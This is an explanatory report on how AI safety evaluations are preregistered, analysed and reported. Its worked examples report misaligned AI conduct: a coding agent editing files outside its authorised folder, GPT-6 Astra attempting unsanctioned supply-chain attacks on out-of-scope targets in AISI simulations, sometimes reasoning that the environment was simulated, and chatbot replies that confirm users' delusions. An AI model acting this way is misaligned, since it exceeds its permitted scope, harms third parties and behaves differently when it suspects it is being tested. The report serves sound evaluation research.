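Preregistration means depositing a dated evaluation plan before the results exist. Anyone can later compare the plan with the report to see which decisions preceded the results. Medical researchers routinely preregister their studies, but Gringras describes the practice as virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation.

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a six-phase procedure for AI evaluations: setting the goals, designing the evaluation, planning the project, collecting the data, analysing it, and drawing conclusions. At the end of the planning phase, the evaluator submits the plan to a repository that records the date. The plan can be public or private, and keeping it private helps if publishing the details would spoil the test. In the last step of the final phase, the evaluator adds a report that explains every departure from the plan.

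For the coding agent, the plan would state how the 1,200 sessions are to be drawn, the rules for exclusions and interrupted runs, the original definition of failure and the intended calculation. It would also state that the agent attempts each session once. A reader of the plan could then see that the rule about links was added later.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes preregistration as including a draft of the report, which the team reviews and approves before it starts work with the model. Drafting the report with blanks for the results can reveal a missing denominator or an undefined category while there is still time to fix it.

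Carro and colleagues argue that preregistration still allows exploration and changes. In their view, evaluators can depart from the plan as long as they explain the departures, and the plan is there to show which decisions came before the results and which came after. This answers the objection that evaluations have to adapt because new models cheat or refuse in unexpected ways, or solve every problem in a test that was hard when it was planned. An evaluator who follows an outdated plan may then measure the wrong thing.

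The registered plan for *Safety Under Scaffolding* included 500 questions meant to test sycophancy (flattering the user), but they turned out to ask for facts about AI systems, such as whether the model uses a technique called self-attention. Gringras replaced the questions after data collection had begun. The study registered the new questions in an addendum and kept the old ones, which had 12,000 results, as a comparison. Following the original plan exactly would have produced a sycophancy score that didn't measure sycophancy, but without a registered plan, the study could have dropped the old questions without readers ever knowing.

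The paper also has a table of nine points where the study departed from the plan at some stage. The current version follows the plan on four of them. The other departures include a sixth model, a different statistical method and a configuration error, which set a limit of 1,024 tokens in every configuration although the plan allowed 2,048 for some answers. The study probably lost some data as a result, since 519 of the 625 empty responses it excluded had reached the output limit.

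A second objection is that preregistration takes too much work at the start. Carro and colleagues respond that evaluators have to do most of this work eventually, and that it is cheaper to discover a shortage of test cases before paying for the runs. They add that the UK's AI Security Institute has reported using preregistration to speed up its evaluations. But they concede that their procedure is a poor fit for very short deadlines, purely exploratory work and routine tests with settled methods. Outside evaluators who get a few days with a model before its release might manage only a one-page plan, but that would still be enough to specify what counts as a failure and how many runs to do.

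There is little direct evidence that PREP-Eval makes AI evaluations more accurate. Carro and colleagues illustrate it with five existing studies and one hypothetical one, so none of their examples shows it being used to plan new work. The case for it is based mostly on experience in other fields, and they cite evidence that preregistration tends to reduce false positives there.

A dated plan also can't prove that the evaluator had no results when writing it. They could run the tests privately, write a plan that fits the results and then register it. Carro and colleagues argue that reviewing the plan discourages this, because reviewers may ask for changes that the finished study can't accommodate. An evaluator could also register several plans and mention only one. A public registry makes that easier to detect, but a private deposit doesn't unless someone else can see all of its entries.

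### Reporting every reasonable analysis

Even with fixed cases and fixed runs, there may be several defensible ways to calculate the result. For the coding agent, the evaluator could use the old or the new definition, include or leave out the 40 refusals, and report the grader's flags as they are or correct them for grading errors. That makes eight combinations:

| | All 1,080 sessions | Without the 40 refusals |
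|---|---|---|
| Old definition, uncorrected | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| New definition, uncorrected | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| Old definition, corrected | 2.9% | 3.1% |
| New definition, corrected | 3.85% | 4.1% |

The corrected figures assume that the grader's error rates are the same in every row and column. An evaluator could plausibly justify reporting 2.9% to make the agent look safe or 5.2% to make it look unsafe. The eight rates don't all measure the same thing, since those that leave out refusals cover only sessions in which the agent took on the work. The evaluator should still choose the main calculation in advance and publish the others beside it.

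A specification curve is a systematic version of this. Researchers list the reasonable choices, calculate the result for many combinations and show how much it varies. The registered plan for *Safety Under Scaffolding* listed 29 choices, and the study covered some of them in a main set of 18 analyses and a broader exploratory set of 384. This was another departure from the plan, which had called for 1,000 to 2,000 analyses.

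The study examined whether models behave less safely inside a scaffold, the software that organises a model's work into steps. It tested six models on four benchmarks, in four configurations. In the first, the model answered directly. In the other three, the model could use simple tools in a loop (ReAct), a second copy of the model criticised the first one's answer (multi-agent), or a system split each task into parts and combined the results (map-reduce). The study collected 62,808 responses and analysed 60,112 after exclusions.

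With direct answers, 75.9% of responses were safe by the benchmarks' own standards. Map-reduce lowered this by 7.3 percentage points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1). The other two scaffolds each lowered it by 0.8 points, within the plan's two-point margin for a negligible difference.

The 18 main analyses combined three options for which benchmarks to include, three for which models to include, and two for how to treat unreadable answers (count them as unsafe or leave them out). Map-reduce significantly lowered safety in all 18, with the odds of a safe answer between 0.51 and 0.73 times the odds without a scaffold. The multi-agent scaffold had a significant effect in 15 of the analyses, and ReAct in 12.

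Of the 384 exploratory analyses, 256 included map-reduce. It lowered safety in 249 of these, significantly in 233. Results for the multi-agent scaffold were much less consistent. It had slightly lowered safety in the main result, but Gringras reports that 74.2% of the specifications in the broader set showed a significant improvement. Anyone who published just one of these analyses could have claimed, with statistical support, that the scaffold makes models safer or that it makes them less safe.

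Agreement across many analyses doesn't prove that a result is right, because they all use the same data. For example, the mistaken token limit affects them all. The 233 significant results also aren't 233 separate pieces of evidence, and a different list of choices would have given a different count.

The main study's results also led Gringras to test how much question format matters, because map-reduce often removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions when it split them up. On 220 questions in both formats, switching from multiple choice to open-ended answers changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 points, depending on the benchmark. On the sycophancy questions, the share of non-sycophantic answers rose from 33.7% to 53.3%. The two formats also had different scoring methods, so these gaps don't show that the models themselves became safer.

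Gringras fixed the design of this experiment before collecting its data but after seeing the main results, and therefore labels it exploratory. The label is useful because the idea for the experiment came from a pattern in the main data that may have been partly due to chance. New data on the same question can confirm or contradict that pattern.

### The coding agent's log entry

The coding agent's evaluator would record the change to the failure definition like this:

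| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 2.0.0, replacing 1.0.0 |
| Change | A file's real location decides whether it is outside the authorised folder. Previously, the path typed by the agent decided. |
| Reason | The agent had edited outside files through links that the old rule treated as part of the folder |
| Results seen by then | The first grading of all 1,080 sessions |
| Sessions affected | All 1,080 regraded, none rerun |
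| Old definition | 46 flags, 4.3% (95% interval 2.9–5.7%) |
| New definition | 54 flags, 5.0% (95% interval 3.5–6.5%) |

The entry would also include its date. Regrading every session matters because the new rule can remove failures as well as add them. If the agent types a path that appears to lead outside the folder but reaches a file inside it, the session is a failure under the old rule but not the new one. The evaluator looked for such sessions among the original 46 flags and found none.

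The evaluator uses 5.0% as the main result because the new definition matches what the company wants to know, and prints 4.3% next to it. Both rates are below the 6% limit the company had set for the sample, so the change doesn't affect that comparison. If the limit had been 4.5%, the agent would have met it only under the registered definition, and the company would have had to decide which definition its limit was meant for.

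## What reporting standards require and what developers disclose

The company left 100 of the coding agent's sessions out of the count and changed the definition of failure along the way. Outsiders who see its 5.0% failure rate would know this only if the company published it. Researchers and governments have written several standards for what evaluators should publish, and three recent studies have checked what developers disclose.

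### What the standards ask for

The standard closest to the five records, *REFORMS checklist template* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues), comes from another field. It contains 32 questions for scientists who use machine learning in their research, for example to predict which patients will fall ill. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for the reports that AI developers publish with new models. Its first version covers only benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities that someone could misuse.

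Four more documents come from governments. NIST announced AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests, on 30 January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and asked for comments by 31 March. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still linked to that draft in its best-practice document in July, and NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version since. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada wrote *What information should AI evaluators share?* as part of a series of posts by members of the network. The fourth document is Appendix 3 in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

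All six are voluntary. Kapoor and colleagues let authors and referees decide which items matter for a given study. Developers can also decline to follow the EU's code, but they must still comply with the EU's AI Act. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, explains that they may show compliance in other ways. The Commission was due to start enforcing the Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026.

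Four of the documents have items or headings that match some of the five records. A dash means the document has no matching item.

| Record | REFORMS | STREAM | International network | Canadian guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Population (1a), frame and sampling method (3b), why the frame is representative (3g) | Number of test items (2.i) | What the benchmark measures and how that fits the purpose (B.2) | Description of the dataset and the context of use |
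| Exclusions | Which cases and why (4a), treatment of corrupt ones (4b) | – | – | – |
| Missing outcomes | Percentage of missing data (3f) | – | – | – |
| Adjudication | Labelling process (3a), definition of the outcome (3d) | Grading criteria (2.iii), agreement between human graders (2.iv-c), checks on a model grader (2.v-c) | Checks of a model grader against people (C.1.2), the grader's logs (C.3) | Scoring method, the grader's prompt and version, extent of human checks |
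| Later changes | – | Whether the developer preregistered what would disprove its conclusions (6.ii) | Each change, its reason and its effect (C.1.1), settings tried and dropped (C.1.2) | – |

Only REFORMS has items on exclusions. If the company followed it, readers would learn that the evaluator drew the sessions from the session log and left some out because their repositories could not be rebuilt. Under item 3e, the company would also report that the sessions came from 240 users, because the item covers the number of distinct individuals when some contribute several observations. Kapoor and colleagues recommend showing the steps from the raw data to the final set in a flow chart, much like the CONSORT diagram.

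Item 3f, on missing data, fits an AI evaluation less well. It requires the percentage missing in each outcome class, which works for a study that lacks some patients' blood pressure but has everyone's diagnosis. The 20 crashed sessions are missing the outcome itself, so the evaluator can't sort them into failures and non-failures, but could break them down by cause or session length instead. REFORMS also has no item on changes made after someone has seen the results, so the company could follow it fully without mentioning the 4.3% under the original definition.

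STREAM is stronger on grading. Its reporting criteria include who or what graded the answers, how the grading worked, and whether anyone compared a model grader with people or with other graders. But an evaluator with 1,200 test items could still report the number as 1,080 without mentioning the other 120.

The network's document covers later changes most fully. An evaluator who followed it would record both definitions of failure, the reason for the switch and its effect on the rate. However, the document excludes red-team tests, the interpretation of results, and tests of agents and behavioural tendencies, so the coding agent's evaluation is out of scope on two grounds. The network also advises evaluators to read transcripts, particularly those of failed runs. This is a good way to find bugs, but a poor basis for excluding runs unless someone checks the other runs too.

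The Canadian guidance is for all kinds of evaluators. It adds a statement of any conflict of interest, such as a financial tie to the developer, which the five records lack. An evaluator who used REFORMS for the data, STREAM for the grading and the network's document for later changes would cover most of the five records. The main gap would be runs that end without an outcome, even though crashes and interruptions are common in tests of agents.

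The NIST draft sorts its practices by stage of work, from choosing an objective to reporting results. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, quotes the draft's advice in practice 3.2 to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". If the company published item-level results, with each of the 1,200 sessions drawn marked as a failure, a non-failure, an exclusion or a missing outcome, readers could count each category themselves.

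The Princeton researchers want evaluators to run each task several times and publish how much the outcome varies. An agent that always fails on the same tenth of its tasks has the same failure rate as one that fails on a different tenth each time, but users can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails. NIST's draft covers only automated benchmarks and focuses on what models can do, but NIST expects to produce voluntary guidelines for other kinds of evaluation.

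Appendix 3 of the EU's code is broader. According to the network's summary, evaluations must demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) had proposed the same three aims, plus portability, for evaluations in the EU when no quality standard existed. External validity means that test results also hold in real use, which a developer could hardly show without a sampling record. But all three terms describe qualities of an evaluation, so two developers could both claim to have them while publishing very different records.

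Under the appendix, developers should also use the best current methods to draw out as much of a model's ability as they can. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), this effort should match both what people misusing the model could achieve and how developers expect people to use it. Tests matched to misuse support claims about what a model can do. Claims about frequency are usually about ordinary use, which only the tests matched to expected use resemble.

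### What developers publish

The most detailed of the three studies, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025), compared only three reports with STREAM. These were OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025 and chosen from among the most detailed available. For most tests, two analysts scored each criterion separately and then settled disagreements with the third author. The companies' safety teams also had a chance to object.

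STREAM has 28 criteria, but at most 23 apply to a typical test because some are alternatives, such as those for human graders and those for model graders. Of those 23, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were met only partly, and seven were not met by any report. The unmet criteria include giving an example question, describing in full how the testers drew out the model's abilities, and stating what result would have changed the conclusion.

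Reporting on any single test scored lower than this combined result. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. The developers could improve by copying one another. For example, on a virology test that all three used, only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals, and only the other two compared the model with human experts.

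The same virology test shows how a missing explanation can mislead readers. OpenAI used a format in which the model picks one right answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the earlier model o1. SecureBio, which made the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must find every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's report named the format but did not warn that it might hide an improvement.

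All three authors also helped write STREAM, so they were judging developers by their own standard, which was published after the reports. They acknowledge that three reports on one subject are too few to represent the industry, and their impression was that reporting had become more detailed over time. Even a perfect score would not have shown how the developers treated exclusions or missing outcomes, because STREAM doesn't cover them.

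Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) conducted a far broader but much less detailed review in *Evaluation Cards*. They used software to combine results from leaderboards, evaluation programs and direct contributions into one database of 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. (The main text gives the number of results as 101,955.) They then checked which details accompanied each result.

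They first checked for the settings needed to rerun a test, such as the limit on the length of the model's output. At least one was missing for 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For tests of agents, the evaluation plan and the limits on the runs were always missing. Without those limits, readers can't tell whether a timeout in the test would also have happened in use.

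Developers reported their results in less detail than outside evaluators did. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, the database had results from both the developer and an outside evaluator. On average, the outside evaluators supplied 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers supplied none. Of all pairs, 98.2% had results from only one party. Of 181 groups where several organisations had reported the same metric, 94 had scores that differed by more than 5%. That threshold doesn't allow for random error, so some of the gaps on small benchmarks may be due to chance.

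The benchmarks themselves were also thinly documented. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the details that Reuel and colleagues looked for, or three fields out of 28. No benchmark had a link to a preregistered plan.

These figures describe only what reached the database, and developers may have published more. The software may miss a setting that a developer states in the text of a long report. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description for the software to use, which must account for part of the low median. The preregistration result has a similar weakness, because a plan may exist without anyone having entered a link to it. Gringras, for instance, registered the plan for *Safety Under Scaffolding*. The 96.5% is therefore better evidence that readers can't easily find the settings than that developers keep them secret.

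Kaur checked whether nine public documents on leading models gave the numerator and denominator behind their failure rates. Only one result for a yes-or-no harm came with exact figures for both, probably the four in 328 prompts for Claude 2. None of the documents gave the information about clusters that readers would need to calculate a margin of error.

The numerator and denominator matter because a reported 5% could be one failure in 20 runs or 54 in 1,080. One failure in 20 is compatible with any true rate from about 0.1% to 25%. Kaur calls the review preliminary and plans to publish the full audit separately. Until then, the finding depends on one researcher's reading of nine documents, and Kaur doesn't explain how they were chosen. The finding would be easy to check by looking for the two numbers in each document.

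The three studies offer little evidence on exclusions and missing outcomes. OpenAI named the 23 problems it left out when it tested GPT-4.1, and the UK's AI Security Institute gave the exact number of runs in which agents took unsanctioned actions, so evaluators can publish such details. Nobody seems to have measured how often developers do so.

### Objections to publishing more

Developers keep many tests private because a model that has trained on the questions will score too well. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada points out that evaluators have to withhold a large proportion of a test, because developers could use the published part to generate similar training material.

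Disclosing how many questions a test has, how the evaluator chose them and how many the evaluator later dropped would not help anyone train a model to pass it. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 listed 33 questions in a private test on biological weapons, but readers couldn't tell whether they called for recalling facts or for planning. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single example question, which would make this clearer at little risk.

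A private test makes it easier to swap cases unnoticed. An evaluator can guard against this by publishing a cryptographic hash of the case list before the first run. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character in the file produces a different code. An auditor who later receives the list can confirm that it is the original and recount the cases. Kaur and the Canadian department also want independent bodies to hold some test sets.

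Privacy is a bigger obstacle when the cases come from real users. The coding agent's sessions contain programmers' code and messages, which the company may have no right to publish. It could still publish the number of sessions drawn, excluded, missing and failed, along with the selection rule, the definition of failure and the change log. OpenAI did something similar when it published failure rates from about 1.3 million conversations and listed the kinds of traffic it had left out. The company would need to be careful with small groups, because the failure rate for a team with one user would reveal how often that person's sessions failed.

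Readers who can't see transcripts can miss how an agent fails. The Princeton researchers read the full records of agents on a customer-service benchmark and found that the most common violation was wrong charges and refunds, which the final scores would not have revealed. For sensitive data, Kapoor and colleagues suggest releasing an artificial dataset or sharing the real one on request. Artificial sessions could show readers what the agent's work looks like, but they couldn't confirm that 54 real sessions were failures. An auditor could confirm this by repeating the 200-session check described earlier on the company's own machines and taking away only the totals.

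Some material is too dangerous to publish, particularly in tests of chemical, biological or hacking abilities. McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer leave it out of the report, show it to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report. The Canadian guidance distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer, who may need details of a weakness to fix it. It suggests giving the public a general description of a dangerous test set and possibly some artificial examples.

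Total counts are rarely dangerous, but a list of success rates for each attack method would help attackers choose which one to try first. The evaluator could publish the overall rate and give the breakdown to the developer and a trusted body.

How useful an auditor's statement is depends on what the auditor checked. "The tests followed good practice" is only an opinion. It would be more useful for the auditor to report recounting the exclusions and regrading a random sample of runs, and to give the number of errors found.

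The EU's code may make such auditors easier to find. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises Appendices 3.4 and 3.5, which require developers to bring in qualified outside evaluators unless the model is already proven to be comparably safe or the developer can't find anyone after a reasonable effort. The evaluators follow strict security rules and get access that includes the model's written reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards. They can then run their own tests, but they would also need the developer's logs to check the exclusions in the developer's tests.

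A more ordinary objection is that reporting takes time and effort. McCaslin and colleagues note that developers write their reports on tight commercial schedules, and Reuel and colleagues argue that filling in forms by hand duplicates work and has never caught on widely. The network considers it an open question which items evaluators with few resources should prioritize.

Kaur replies that developers already have everything a good report needs. They do have the counts, because the evaluator needs them to calculate the rate. But one item on Kaur's list, how often a red-teaming method succeeds against a model known to be unsafe, may take new runs to measure. The coding agent's evaluator could copy out the counts in minutes, but hand-labelling 200 sessions could take days.

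An evaluator with little time should therefore start by reporting the numbers of cases drawn, excluded, missing and failed, the definition of failure, and any changes to it, because nobody else can reconstruct these. A reader can work out a rough margin of error from the counts and the number of clusters, but can't recover the number of crashed runs from a percentage. Reuel and colleagues hope to reduce the work by filling in records automatically, but their system leaves out decisions such as fixes made halfway through a test, because these seldom appear in published results. Someone still has to record those decisions, which is much easier on the day than months later.

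The last objection is that a completed checklist can make poor work look respectable. STREAM, for example, assesses how well a developer reports a test, not the quality of the test. An evaluator could use a badly biased sample, describe it accurately and meet every criterion. Totals such as 11 of 23 also weight all criteria equally, so stating the number of questions counts as much as stating what would have changed the conclusion. The Canadian guidance warns that rigid standards may encourage gaming. Reuel and colleagues show readers which details are missing, without assigning grades or pass marks.

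This is a good argument against badges and total scores, but a much weaker one against publishing the numbers themselves. A company can get credit for "Exclusions reported: yes" without telling readers how many sessions it excluded or why. If it writes "We excluded 100 of 1,200 sessions because we could not rebuild their repositories", readers can work out how much those sessions could change the failure rate. Readers can also criticise a biased sample more easily once the evaluator has described it.

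A checklist cannot detect invented numbers. McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. A developer willing to falsify its results in the same way could still fill in every field of a reporting standard. To catch the falsification, an auditor would have to compare the published counts with the original logs and rerun some of the cases.

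## Writing the claim and checking a published one

The coding agent's evaluator has now made every record that a reader needs, and together they fit on one page:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target population | One month's 40,000 sessions, with the agent version, tools and permission settings in use that month |
| Sampling frame | The session log, which lists every session |
| Selection | 240 users, drawn in proportion to their number of sessions, then five sessions from each; every session had a 3% chance |
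| Test conditions | One attempt per session, from the files as they stood at the start and the request in the user's own words |
| Flow | 1,200 drawn; 100 excluded because the evaluator could not rebuild the repository; 1,100 attempted; 20 lost to crashes; 1,080 classed |
| Unit | Session |
| Failure | The agent creates, edits, moves or deletes at least one file outside the folder that the user had authorised by then; the file's real location decides |
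| Refusals and timeouts | 40 refusals count as non-failures; the files changed before the limit decide the class of 40 timeouts |
| Grader | A language model with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, both treated as exact |
| Change after results | A new failure definition (2.0.0) after the first grading, which raised the flagged sessions from 46 to 54 |
| Flagged rate | 54 of 1,080, or 5.0% (95% interval 3.5–6.5%) |
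| Rate corrected for grading errors | 3.85% (about 1.9–5.8%) |
| Bounds with the 20 crashes | 3.8–5.6% |
| Bounds with the 20 crashes and the 100 exclusions | 3.5–13.5% |

A real record would also include dates and the grader's exact version and prompt. The record gives the flagged rate next to the corrected one because the correction depends on how accurately the grader's two error rates were measured. Someone who later measures them more accurately can redo the calculation from the 54 and the 1,080.

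The interval and the bounds are on separate lines because they have to be narrowed in different ways. Drawing more sessions would narrow the interval but not the bounds, which come from missing outcomes. Rebuilding half of the 100 excluded repositories would take about four percentage points off the wider bounds and barely change the interval.

Unlike the interval, the bounds also have no probability attached, since 13.5% is what the rate would be if every missing session were a failure. Merging the interval and the bounds would give a range of roughly 1.7–15%. A company that saw only this range might pay for a bigger test when it needed to repair some old repositories instead.

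### Three ways to word the result

The record supports this sentence:

> When rerun, about 4% of that month's sessions with a clear outcome (95% interval 1.9–5.8%) involved a change to at least one file outside the authorised folder. Because 10% of the sampled sessions had no clear outcome, the rate in the whole sample could be anywhere from 3.5% to 13.5%.

The claim includes "when rerun" because the evaluator watched new attempts, not the original sessions. "That month's" specifies the population. The claim uses "about 4%" instead of 3.85% because two decimal places would suggest more precision than the interval supports. A company that wants something shorter could restrict the claim to sessions with repositories it can rebuild, which would leave only the 20 crashes in doubt.

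The sentence "The agent changes files without permission in about 4% of sessions" is in the present tense, which implies that the rate measured in one month at one company also applies to other months and other companies. That depends on whether those other sessions, and the agent version used in them, resemble the ones in the sample. A second sample from a later month would help the company check this for its own sessions, but not for those at other companies.

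The data also don't support the claim "Fewer than 6% of the month's sessions involved an unauthorised change," although it names the right population and is compatible with the corrected rate. The outcomes of the 120 missing sessions are unknown. If 31 of them, about a quarter, were failures, the rate in the sample would reach 6%, and the excluded sessions may well be harder than the rest. Even with random error alone, the interval reaches 5.8%, just under the claimed limit.

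### A reader's order of checks

Someone who reads a published failure rate rarely has a page like the one above. It saves time to begin with the faults that no later calculation can repair:

1. Decide what kind of claim it is. If the claim is only that a system can fail in some way, one confirmed failure is enough and most of the other checks can wait. A comparison needs the same cases, conditions and grading for both systems.
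2. Find out how the evaluator got the cases. If nobody can say what chance a real occasion had of entering the test, treat the number as a rate on that test only.
3. Look for the numerator, the denominator and the unit. If there is only a percentage, set the frequency claim aside.
4. Compare the denominator with the number of cases drawn. If some are missing, compute worst-case bounds from the difference. If the evaluator doesn't give the number drawn, the rate describes only the runs that somebody chose to count.
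5. Read the definition of failure and look for the grader's error rates. Without a definition, set the claim aside. With a definition but no error rates, treat the number as a rate of flags, many of which may be false if failures are rare.
6. Look for changes made after results were known. If there is no log, the number could be one of several that the evaluator calculated, and a result on fresh cases deserves more trust.

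The fourth check can take seconds. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra completed an AISI network simulation in all 11 runs that finished, and that an unrelated infrastructure problem ended a twelfth run early. Its success rate over the 12 runs was between 92% and 100%, depending on how the lost run is counted. The small number of runs adds more uncertainty than the lost run does, since 11 successes out of 11 are compatible with a true rate as low as 76%.

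AISI also disclosed that a setup error had given the models more initial access to internal systems than intended. The error doesn't change the count, but it means the success rate is for an attacker who already has a foothold in the network. The rate may be lower for an attacker who starts outside.

### AISI's result for GPT-6 Astra

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's tests of whether OpenAI's models attack targets outside the scope of a hacking exercise. It reports main rates of 29% for GPT-6 Astra, 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the first two as 29.2% and 6.3%.

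In every run, other language models simulated the computers and people involved. The tested model had a list of permitted targets, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Most scenarios began with a summary of earlier attempts, all of which had failed. AISI switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block harmful cyber activity.

| Field | Mark | What Souly and colleagues give |
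|---|---|---|
| Target population | Partly disclosed | A type of simulated exercise, with no population of real occasions |
| Sampling frame | Disclosed | 100 scenarios written by a language model |
| Test conditions | Disclosed | Classifiers off, maximum reasoning effort, at most 200 turns |
| Exclusions | Not found | No count of discarded runs |
| Missing outcomes | Partly disclosed | Some runs used up their budget at an earlier stage; no count |
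| Unit and counts | Partly disclosed | One run, five per scenario; the main text has no totals behind the main rates |
| Failure definition | Disclosed | The model tries to deliver malicious code to a codebase outside the scope |
| Grader | Partly disclosed | Language models whose prompts researchers refined and validated by human review; no error rates |
| Changes after results | Partly disclosed | Several changes, described without dates |

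The second check shows that 29.2% is a rate on this test only. The prompt for writing the scenarios included guidance on what tends to elicit the behaviour, AISI modelled the exercise on recent incidents, and no real task had a known chance of being selected. The figure therefore doesn't estimate how often GPT-6 Astra attacks outsiders in hacking exercises generally, let alone in all its work.

One of AISI's experiments shows how much the rate depends on details of the scenario. Souly and colleagues chose the ten scenarios in which GPT-6 Astra had most often gone out of scope in early testing. The model reached the most severe stage in 26 of 50 runs of these scenarios. After they added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the instructions, it reached that stage in 4 of 49 runs.

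The choice of those ten scenarios inflates the 26 of 50, but it doesn't bias the 29.2% if that rate covers all 100 scenarios equally. Whether it does is somewhat unclear, because according to the description the remaining 90 were used to measure behaviour "across the full distribution of scenarios".

Readers can check the reported percentages against the number of runs. Five runs of 100 scenarios make 500, and 29.2% of 500 is 146. But no whole number of failures in 500 runs gives GPT-5.6 Sol's 6.3%, since 31 would be 6.2% and 32 would be 6.4%. The same is true of 450 runs, the total for 90 scenarios. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore probably had some other number of runs, which could be due to lost runs, extra runs or a different set of scenarios. The experiment with the added sentence also has 49 runs where the design implies 50. Depending on the outcome of the missing run, the rate over all 50 would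 be 8% or 10%.

Runs that used up their budget leave a larger gap. Souly and colleagues call their rates a lower bound on what longer runs would have shown, which is fair if the grader raised few false flags. A reader can't compute an upper bound without knowing how many runs used up their budget.

The definition matters when others report the result. Help Net Security writes that the model "completed" an attack in 29.2% of runs. In the paper, the final stage includes attempts that the simulated owner of the code blocked, so the share of runs in which an attack succeeded may be lower. The headline's phrase "despite being told not to" best fits the 4 of 49 runs with the added sentence. The standard instructions listed the permitted targets but didn't explicitly rule out others.

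The result is much stronger as a comparison. If both models attempted all 100 scenarios and the five runs of a scenario always ended the same way, each rate would rest on only 100 independent outcomes. The gap of 23 percentage points would still have a margin of error of only about 10 points either way. Grading errors are also unlikely to reverse the result. If the grader had the same error rates as the coding agent's grader, correcting for them would change 29.2% to 35% and 6.3% to 5.5%.

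It is harder to tell whether the simulation affected both models equally. Souly and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra often wrote that parts of its environment were simulated, apparently more often than the older models did, and sometimes gave this as a reason for going ahead. Part of the gap may therefore exist because GPT-6 Astra is more willing to act in what looks like a simulation. They say they can't confidently attribute the gap to this. They also argue that the model broke the rules of the exercise whether or not it believed the targets were real.

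AISI's 0% for GPT-5.5 comes from a smaller subset of the scenarios, and the main text doesn't give the subset's size. If there were 50 independent runs, the true rate on such scenarios could still be as high as 5.8%, and with 150 it could be as high as 2%.

AISI also made the simulation more realistic after early testing and, after seeing the results, manually sorted the runs into stages. Both choices were reasonable, but a reader can't see what the rates were before them. OpenAI keeps a dated change log at the top of its system card for the same model, a format that would be easy to copy. An entry from 22 September 2026 records that a misconfiguration led to new scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions. The entry omits the old scores, so only someone who had saved the first version could tell how much the scores changed.

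The result therefore supports the claims that GPT-6 Astra does this and that it does so more often than previous OpenAI models, but only for simulations with the classifiers off. AISI worded its announcement of 28 September 2026 this way, writing that "in simulations" the model does this "more frequently than previous OpenAI models", a comparison that needs no percentage.

### Anthropic's study of Claude conversations

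The second claim is based on a much better sample. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and their two co-authors are outside researchers. The study looks for conversations that could disempower the user by encouraging false beliefs or by taking over the user's moral judgements or personal decisions. Its best-known result is that 0.076% of conversations had severe "reality distortion potential", for example because Claude confirmed a delusion.

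A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations that were irrelevant to the question, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious intent. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| Field | Mark | What Sharma and colleagues give |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | Disclosed | Consumer conversations on Claude.ai, 12–19 December 2025 |
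| Sampling frame and selection | Disclosed | A random sample of that traffic |
| Exclusions | Partly disclosed | The screening rule; the main text has no count of what it removed |
| Missing outcomes | Partly disclosed | A warning that nobody could see what users did afterwards; the main text has no count of conversations without a rating |
| Unit and counts | Partly disclosed | One conversation, with rates and a rounded total |
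| Clusters | Partly disclosed | A statement that the analysis doesn't follow users across conversations |
| Failure definition | Disclosed | A description of each level of severity, and the full prompts |
| Grader | Partly disclosed | Summary figures on agreement with people, with details in an appendix |
| Changes after results | Partly disclosed | Four supplementary measures chosen after initial analyses; no dated log in the main text |

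This study passes the second check, which AISI's could not. Each conversation came from real use, so the rate reflects what happened on Claude.ai that week. Only about 60% of the conversations were with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rate doesn't describe a single model.

The published intervals suggest that screening did not inflate the rate by shrinking the denominator. For conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, the rate was 0.048%, with a 95% interval of 0.045–0.052%. An interval that narrow requires about 1.5 million conversations, so most of those screened out must have stayed in the denominator as non-failures.

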